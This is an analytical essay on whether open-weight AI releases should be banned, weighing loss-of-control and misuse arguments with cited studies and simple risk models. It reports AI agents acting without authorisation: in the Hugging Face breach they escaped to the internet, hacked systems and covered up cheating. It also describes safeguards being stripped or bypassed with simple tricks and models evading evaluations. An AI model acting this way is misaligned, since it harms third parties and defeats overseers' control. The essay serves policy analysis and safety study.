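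But some improvements take little computing power. In six months, those 64 chips could supply the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Large cloud companies and governments own far more chips than that, and they can download weights like anyone else. A model that escaped might also rent or steal computing power.

The limit on compute is a good reason not to fear that somebody will turn Kimi K3 into a superintelligence at home. It is less reassuring about the model in premise 1, which could cause a catastrophe without being improved after release.

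### Copies without a common operator

Premise 3 is the best supported, since a developer that published a superintelligent model would lose the same controls over it as over any other published model. Toh and Jain add that tests of the original model reveal little about its altered versions. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing power. A regulator could thoroughly examine and approve a model but have no opportunity to examine the thousands of versions other people make.

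Developers of closed models rely partly on training values into their models to prevent loss of control. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that such training gives little or no protection in open models.

The number of operators matters even if most of them are careful. Suppose 10,000 people run a dangerous model independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

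1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

These numbers are invented, and a single runaway copy on modest hardware might not achieve much. They show only that a small risk per operator can add up to a large risk overall.

Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that closed developers have much of an off switch. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, he argues that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people it fears were never customers. This is a fair point about criminals who can use another company's model, but it applies less well to loss of control, where the danger comes from the system itself. A company can stop its own agents if they misbehave on its own servers, whoever its customers are. It would lose that ability if a copy of the weights escaped, so premise 3 can also be true of a model that its developer never meant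 to publish.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case of AI agents acting without authorisation involved a closed laboratory. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had compromised parts of the systems that run its site. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its internal cyber tests, in which it had reduced the models' safeguards. Commey recounts that on 26 August OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model, IM1, as the main driver. The company found that its agents had collaborated without permission, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's models also compromised computer systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments.

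OpenAI had never published IM1, so a ban on releasing model weights would not have prevented the breach. Defenders of open weights can reasonably ask why Congress should start by restricting publication when the agents that got out belonged to a company that publishes almost none of its models' weights.

It is less clear how much the breach reveals about superintelligence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, although it accepts that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. Volition may not matter much, because an agent that breaks into other people's systems to get a good test score does the same damage either way. But OpenAI could still shut its agents down, so this was a failure of control that people could correct rather than a full loss of control.

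The breach also gives some support to the case against publishing weights. OpenAI had the agents' records and could reconstruct what they had done. Someone running a private copy might keep no records, fail to notice the attack or decide not to report it. Closed laboratories run the most capable agents in the largest numbers, so they would probably have the first serious accidents even if open-weight models were no safer. The lack of a comparable open-weight case by 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that publishing weights is safe.

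### A dilemma for supporters of a ban

If closed models lead by several months, the first model that could cause a catastrophe will probably be closed. If its developer has failed to align it, the catastrophe comes from that model, and a ban on publishing weights does not prevent it. If the developer has aligned it, people will have a powerful and trustworthy system some months before a dangerous open-weight model exists, and they can use that time to prepare.

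Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to align AI at present, so open-weight hobbyists are not about to ruin a situation that large companies have under control. If the companies did learn to align their models, those models would have about six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. He expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even after that.

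danielms relies on the first half of the dilemma. He or she thinks the most urgent danger is recursive self-improvement at the frontier laboratories, and that the necessary response is to stop frontier development. Governments could do that without banning open-weight models, data centres or AI in general. The post recommends the Sanders–Casar bill, which would in fact put several restrictions on large open-weight models, but it is right that a release ban is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training.

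The dilemma leaves out closed models that are neither aligned nor catastrophic. A developer might build a model with bad goals but contain it by monitoring everything it does, limiting its internet access and having other systems review its work. Such a model could still be dangerous outside its developer's servers. When an open-weight model reached the same level several months later, its users would have no duty to adopt those controls and often could not afford them. The closed model would not help much with defence, because its own developer would not trust it.

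This intermediate case may be the most likely. Researchers are working on monitoring AI systems as well as aligning them, and a company under commercial pressure may well settle for controlling a model without aligning it. The argument for restricting publication is strongest here, because publishing the weights would remove the controls that had prevented a catastrophe.

### What several months would buy

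Even if closed developers succeed at alignment, their lead over open models is useful only if they recognise the danger, tell others about it and act in time. California's legislature took almost seven months to pass SB 1047, longer than a six-month warning would have allowed, and the governor then vetoed it.

Commey gives a formula that helps here, although he designed it for human adversaries. Some defenders get a powerful model early, before its general release. The chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model is:

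P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain an equivalent model by some other route, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In the paper's main example, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average, and λ is 0.95. A six-month head start then gives defenders a 60 per cent chance of success, and a four-month one gives 50 per cent. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), a six-month head start gives only 18 per cent. The paper's values are illustrative, but the formula shows how much Alexander's argument depends on the speed of the defence as well as the length of the lag.

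Defenders may also have to stay ahead indefinitely. The computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines aligned AI systems staying ahead of misaligned ones and using their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak believes the current path will not achieve this. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

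Published models remain available after better ones arrive. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, warns that later progress may not undo dangerous capabilities that are already public. This worry is stronger for misuse in fields such as biology than for loss of control, because an old model trying to outwit people would face defences that had improved since its release, while a pathogen may be as deadly in ten years as it is now.

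Distillation could shorten the warning further once a closed model is on sale. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that Anthropic has made similar complaints about Chinese firms. The closed developer could delay copying by keeping its model off the market, but that would also keep it from most of the people who need to build defences. Giving more defenders access would create more accounts through which someone might distil the model.

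### What happens if the frontier pauses

The warning-time argument depends on closed developers continuing to improve their models. If they pause for safety reasons, as danielms and MIRI want, their lead over open models may shrink or disappear.

Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind closed developers, a twelve-month pause begins today, and everyone progresses at the same speed as before whenever they are free to work. The outcome depends on who has to stop.

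| Who has to stop | When open-weight models match today's frontier | Position when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers only | Month 6 | Open-weight developers are up to six months ahead |
| Everyone, but only above today's frontier | Month 6 | Both groups are level |
| Everyone, whatever level they have reached | Month 18 | Open-weight developers are still six months behind |

In the first row, the developers who pause out of caution lose their lead to the open-weight developers who do not. The open-weight developers would get at most six months ahead, because leading is usually harder than following. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger models to distil and would have to make their own discoveries. But for part of the pause they would have the most capable models in the world, and anyone could download them.

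The second row is closer to the effect of a compute threshold set at the level of today's best models. Open-weight developers could publish models as good as any closed one, but nobody could build better ones. The first model to exceed that level after the pause might be open or closed, so the six months of warning would be lost. The third row preserves the closed models' lead and delays the spread of today's abilities by a year, but it requires governments to stop developers well below the frontier.

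A release ban alone would not make a pause on only closed developers work, because open-weight developers could keep their new models private and overtake the frontier anyway. danielms is therefore right that a halt does not require a release ban, but it does need to limit training by open-weight developers, including those in China. This is also why Scher and colleagues want a treaty rather than an American pause.

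Slowing development without pausing it can also erase the lead. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. A similar delay at all the American laboratories would shorten the lag behind the best closed models, but Anthropic's delay alone does not as long as Google and OpenAI continue. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. If the wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days and competitors abroad ignored the rule, the Americans would lose about six months over two generations.

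Amodei rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His reason is about China, not open weights, but the two issues overlap because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

### A model of who gets delayed

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey asks when a laboratory that already has a potentially dangerous model should keep it closed. He compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with very few safeguards. His central idea is that withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

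If open-weight models were banned, sophisticated adversaries could still steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders, such as hospitals or the volunteers who maintain common software, may have fewer alternatives than sophisticated adversaries do.

| Variable | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
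| λₛ | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries get a substitute if the laboratory withholds | 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years |
| λ_D | The same rate for defenders | 0.70 a year, an average wait of about 1.43 years |
| qₛ, q_D | How much the model adds to each group's abilities | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers if the model is public without safeguards | 0.62 |
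| b | Yearly benefits of access, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 if hosted, 0.34 if published with safeguards |
| I | One-time cost of being unable to recall the model | 0 if hosted, 0.38 if published with safeguards |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later years less weight | 0.35 |

The welfare from a policy is the sum of its benefits minus harms over time, with later years discounted, minus the one-time cost I. By time t, publication has added to each group's expected ability:

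q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute. If the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, then after one year publication adds about 39% of its full value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers, publication adds almost the full value, because they would have found few substitutes.

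In the simpler version of the model, there is an exact condition for withholding. Let L be the net loss from publishing if sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute, and let M be the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. With θ = L ÷ M, and θ between 0 and 1, the laboratory should prefer hosted access to publication when:

λₛ < ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.53 a year. Withholding is then better if adversaries would need more than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute, and publishing is better if they would need less. Withholding is always better when θ is 1 or more, and publishing is always better when θ is 0 or less.

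Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller model, in which a large advantage for attackers causes disproportionate harm. In the main example, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years works best, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent, the head start in 31.3 per cent, permanent hosting in 18.3 per cent and publication with very few safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and when Commey allowed a wider range of values, permanent hosting was best in 32.3 per cent, almost as often as publication with safeguards.

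For simplicity, the model assumes that the chance of getting a substitute stays constant over time, that one group's success does not affect another's, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. A leak that gave everyone the weights at once would break the second assumption. Nobody has measured the rates at which groups get substitutes, and they cannot be read from the lag figures, which measure the time between releases rather than the time a particular attacker or hospital needs to get a substitute.

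No AI system in the model acts on its own, so loss of control can enter only through I, and the analyst has to decide how large I is. If the analyst thinks publication carries a real chance of human extinction, they will choose an enormous value, which pushes θ above 1 and makes withholding the better choice in the model whatever the substitution rates are. The same equations give the opposite result if the analyst thinks the chance is negligible.

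The model also concerns only one laboratory's choice, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. If a competitor will publish an equally dangerous model in four months, one laboratory's restraint delays the danger by only four months. With effective enforcement, a government ban on all such releases could delay competitors' models too, so it could be worthwhile even where a single company's restraint would achieve little.

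### Acting before the danger is visible

The argument's conclusion requires governments to act in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Alexander thinks politicians hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened, so advocates should push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks superintelligent takeover qualifies because a system planning one would hide its intentions until it was ready. But if closed models reach superintelligence first, early action on them matters most.

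MacCarthy's proposal to ban only the models that fail safety tests would avoid a choice between a permanent ban and no rule. It still means accepting that some releases may become illegal. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can promise to permit every open release and also prevent catastrophes. That is true of any catastrophe a published model could cause. It is an argument for having the power to stop a release, but it doesn't show that the power should be used on today's models.

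Such a rule works only if its tests are reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. An open release approved by mistake could not be undone.

The lag could partly solve this problem. Regulators could watch what closed models do in months of real use and forbid the publication of any model that matches one that has proved dangerous. Legislators would have to pass that rule before the closed model arrived, because the lag is too short to draft it afterwards. The rule would also stop working if a pause let open-weight developers catch up, because regulators would then have no earlier model to learn from.

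## The misuse argument

A model doesn't need goals of its own to be dangerous. If it can do an expert's work for anyone who asks, some of the people who ask will want to hurt others. The misuse argument for a ban runs:

1. A sufficiently capable model would let people without expert skills cause mass harm, such as an epidemic or the collapse of a hospital network.
2. Some people want to cause such harm and mainly lack the skill.
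3. Publishing the weights gives them the model without its safeguards.
4. Defenders who have the same model cannot prevent or repair the damage fast enough.
5. Governments must therefore forbid the publication of models that capable.

Premise 3 holds for most safeguards in use. The dispute is over premises 1 and 4, and the evidence on them differs between biology and hacking.

The misuse argument doesn't require superintelligence and could justify a ban well before anyone builds it. But superintelligence would make the argument stronger, and success at alignment would too, in one respect. A closed developer that knew how to align a superintelligent model could make it refuse to help murderers, but a murderer who had the weights could retrain it to obey. A superintelligent model that reliably obeys its owner is the most dangerous tool a murderer could have. Someone who expects developers to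 solve alignment can therefore worry less about loss of control, but still has to answer the misuse argument.

The argument also supports a different kind of rule, based on how useful a model is to attackers rather than how large it is. It gives a reason to forbid a small model that is good at designing pathogens, but not a very large one that is useless to attackers.

### The pandemic claims of 2023

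The fear that open weights could help someone start a pandemic became prominent in 2023, when Llama 2 was among the best open-weight models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, researchers had volunteers ask Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version without refusals gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that publishing more capable models would enable more people to acquire such viruses.

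Critics replied that the experiment had no comparison group. Volunteers with only a search engine might have found the same facts, so nobody could tell how much the model had helped. Some defenders of open weights also pointed out that electric light and paper help a bioweapons maker too, and nobody proposes to ban those. Many safety advocates answered that they were worried about future models and had never claimed that Llama 2 was dangerous, although others on their side did not clearly distinguish current models from future ones.

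The critics were right about the evidence of 2023. Later experiments have had comparison groups and have used much better models.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

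The team randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. Although all the models were closed, the trial is therefore a rough guide to how much an open-weight model of the same ability would help a novice.

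The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models:

- In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.
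- When the team divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI did harm, to 2.62.

The models were worst at helping with DNA assembly, often giving participants wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

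### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent figures therefore cannot show that AI made no difference. The pooled estimate is more informative, and it suggests that the models did not give the trial's users a very large advantage on ordinary laboratory tasks.

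The trial also did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But participants worked alone, four hours a day, after only four hours of training in how to use AI, whereas a determined group could spend a year on an attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models tested are now well over a year old. On most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, anyone can now download a better model, but nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

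Newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons. Two older experiments, by OpenAI with GPT-4 and by the research institute RAND, had found no significant benefit from AI in planning an attack. The review also reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

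The two kinds of evidence are consistent, because models already give novices a lot of help with planning and analysis but much less with hands-on laboratory work. How dangerous that is depends on the attacker. Someone with laboratory training but little knowledge of virology may need exactly the help that models are good at, and the trial included no such people.

Developers themselves have become less confident that they can rule out misuse. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, and the statement concerned state programmes rather than lone novices. But if open-weight models match it in biology within about a year, a developer will soon release one for which nobody can rule out this risk either. NIST, the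 American standards agency, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 already blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison.

Premise 1 is unproven for biology. No public experiment has shown a novice making a dangerous pathogen with AI, but the reassuring evidence comes from models that people no longer use.

### What open-weight models can do in cyber tests

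Hacking is easier to study because the whole attack happens on computers. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

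GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was a larger advance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic staff, who found the model strong at building complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April, succeeded in 56. Kumari also reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

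Open-weight models did less well in other tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That was still Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. A researcher at another security company gave five models a working exploit for PHP, the language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and asked them to adapt it to a particular site. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that two closed models succeeded within about six hours and three open-weight models failed.

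| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, 32 steps | About step 11 on average | 28.5 steps on average for the best |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, 32 steps | Step 17 on average, one full success in ten | Six or seven full successes in ten for the best |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 successes | 56 for Mythos Preview |
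| GLM-5.3 | Adapting the PHP exploit | Failed after more than 20 hours | Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Adapting the PHP exploit | Failed at the first step | Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded |

One reason to doubt the comparison is that Anthropic competes with Z.ai. A stronger reason is that ExploitBench covers one skill on one piece of software. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview on that benchmark, but the PHP test suggests that GLM-5.3 is much weaker at adapting an attack when conditions change.

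Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the institute's network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far each time.

### What to expect within a year

Predictions about the hacking abilities of open-weight models have so far come true quickly. In July, when the institute reported that the gap was narrowing, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* warned that open models could soon match Mythos. Alexander wrote in August that the industry expected open-weight models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year, and GLM-5.3 arguably was that month.

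Closed models have improved since then. On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a tougher simulated network with modern protections and no planned route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

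GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one could match it on those tasks between January and April 2027. The institute warned in July that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. GLM-5.3 has since repeated one of those jumps in four to five months, at least on ExploitBench.

Zero Energy was easier to break into than a real company in some ways. It had automatic protection but no security staff to notice the intruder, one important Windows defence was off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But many hospitals and local utilities are not well defended, and people worried about open weights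 usually have these victims in mind.

### The attacks of October 2026

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and attacks came to light within a few days. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* lists a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies, a hacker who automated attacks on hundreds of organisations, and flaws in PHP that led governments to take some of their own websites offline. A suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted attack on PHP to take over 25 servers and reach a network connected to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

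It is hard to say how much of this came from open weights. Hackers who attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America used Anthropic's and SpaceX's models as well as Moonshot's, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). They got past some of the safeguards by telling the models that the attack was a harmless test. So criminals use closed models too, though the developers of those models can at least close the criminals' accounts.

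Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, has tried to hold both sides accountable for their predictions. Earlier in the autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 was just as capable and little had changed a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written at the end of October, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by this but admits that he is nervous and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive overhaul of software he expects. He also explains why a flaw does not automatically lead to harm. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have had to get people to visit it.

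The PHP case supports him. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, yet Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of mass compromise by 26 October. Hacktron offers two explanations. The first is that stolen data is hard to sell and hackers fear prison. The second is that almost all the impressive recent exploits came from researchers with access to closed models, and open models were not yet good enough. If the second is right, the apparent absence of mass compromise is due more to open models lagging behind closed ones than to strong defences, and it may end when open models catch up.

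### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

The July industry letter argued that open weights help defenders find and fix flaws. In a passage the Atlantic Council quotes, it said that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The best example for the letter's side is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first asked leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, and the passwords in it, never left the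 company.

A ban that had kept GLM-5.2 unpublished would have slowed that investigation. But the company said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models can also fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Advance approval does not help a small organisation that has not applied before an attack begins, or one that cannot send its data outside its own systems.

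Closed models have also helped defenders a great deal. Fasano and colleagues say that selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Researchers also used closed models to find the PHP flaws. Defenders therefore don't always need published weights, provided that the developer gives the right defenders access early enough.

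Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that details of the PHP attack leaked before a fix was ready, that volunteers did much of the repair, and that the first fix did not cover older versions. Some website owners will take months or years to install the fix. Zhang gives the general reason for pessimism, which is that a defender has to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term. Over a longer period defenders may do better, because a program has a finite number of flaws and each repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's security researchers have begun to prove mathematically that certain software libraries are free of certain kinds of error, so no attacker's model could find those errors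 in them.

Defence is harder in biology than in software. Amodei fears that capable models may let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if everything went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, but people have to manufacture, test and inject a vaccine. Giving every defender an open-weight model would speed up vaccine design but help much less with those later steps.

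Amodei claims that an attack with a new virus would be quick and easy, while defence would be slow. Few people would dispute the second point, but the first is a forecast, and the 2025 trial is some evidence against it. Most novices in the trial could not make even a harmless virus in eight weeks, although somebody else had bought the materials. Attackers, like defenders, face slow physical steps until models or automated laboratories take over the manual work.

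The letter is therefore more persuasive about hacking than about biology. Its signatories mostly make and sell software, and their examples come from there.

### The case for waiting

Alexander accepts most of the misuse argument but opposes acting on it now. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that early action against misuse, like early action against superintelligent takeover, is justified only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

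Hacking does not meet this test. He predicts that criminals would use open-weight models to steal billions of dollars, and that governments would panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed. If defenders using AI proved good enough, governments would not need a ban, and society would have kept the benefits of open models.

Biological attacks frighten him more, but he thinks they also fail the test, for three reasons. First, most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Second, the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person. Third, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will respond by banning everything.

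His reluctance to spend political capital on a losing fight may make sense for a movement, but a legislator who already has the votes need not share it.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that even if it doesn't, hacking alone will alarm people enough.

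A simple calculation shows what the first reply depends on. If incidents that would alert a government happen at random, at an average rate of v a year, and the period between mild and extreme danger lasts w years, then:

chance of no warning = e^(−v × w)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an incident happens once every two years on average and that the period lasts one year. The chance of no warning is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. If AI makes these incidents four times as frequent, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, and Alexander is mostly right. But if faster progress also shortens the period to three months, the chance is 61 per cent again. More frequent attacks make a warning more likely only if their frequency rises by a larger factor than the period shrinks, and Alexander gives no reason to expect that.

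His own evidence also suggests that v will be low. If the typical attack kills nobody, an attack twice as effective would also kill nobody. An attack that killed two people instead of one would not look like the work of AI unless investigators found the attacker's conversations with a model. Someone running a private copy could delete those conversations.

The larger difficulty is that deaths may not rise smoothly with the attacker's ability. Anthrax letters kill roughly in proportion to how many the attacker sends and how well he prepares them. With a contagious virus, a slight improvement in the attacker's ability may make the difference between infecting nobody and starting an epidemic. A series of small anthrax attacks might still alarm a government in time, but the first successful attack with AI's help might not be small if it used a contagious virus.

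October 2026 was an early test of the second reply, that hacking would be enough. In response to the attacks, the National Security Agency told website owners to install the PHP fix or go offline, and Japan's prime minister urged people to do the same. But by early December the United States had not banned open releases. The main response in Congress was the House chairmen's report, which recommended limits on Chinese models in government and infrastructure and more American open-weight models. Alexander could say that the damage was still too small, or that too little of it involved open weights. Even so, after a hacking crisis a government may respond with rules about hacking, which a model that is poor at hacking but good at virology would pass.

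Any ban that follows a disaster would also come too late for the models already public. This matters little if the most dangerous published model has only doubled the threat, but a great deal if developers have published several better ones while investigators were working out what happened.

Alexander's reply is good enough for hacking, where damage accumulates, victims notice and society can recover from the first large attack. It probably also works for crude biological attacks. It does not work for contagious pathogens, because the first clear warning could be the pandemic itself. By his own test, that is a reason to act beforehand. The urgency depends on premise 1, for which the evidence is still thin.

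Governments could act beforehand without banning open weights in general. Amodei wants mandatory tests that would cover biological risks, and he thinks even China might agree to them, since a pandemic would harm it too. However, Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a serious weakness, because a regulator would still have to decide what to do with a model that experts had failed to prove dangerous.

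## Whether a ban is disproportionate

Someone can accept that an open-weight model may one day help start a pandemic and still think a ban is disproportionate. The answer depends on how closely the ban is limited to dangerous models, how much users of other models would lose, and whether a less restrictive measure would prevent as much harm.

### What publication adds

Defenders of open weights usually start by asking how much a release changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the answer marginal risk. It is the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. If a model only repeats what Wikipedia explains about a virus, it adds nothing. For each kind of misuse, they want analysts to:

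1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. show evidence of what open models add;
5. estimate how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven published studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, against these steps and judged six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk. In their own analysis, the researchers rated the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make with an open image model running on a laptop.

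The rating for hacking is out of date. In early 2024 the paper's 25 authors knew of no attacker who had used an open model to find software flaws automatically, but GLM-5.3 now builds exploits nearly as well as a closed model that Anthropic held back. Some of the authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The method is still useful because it requires both sides to say what they are comparing a release with.

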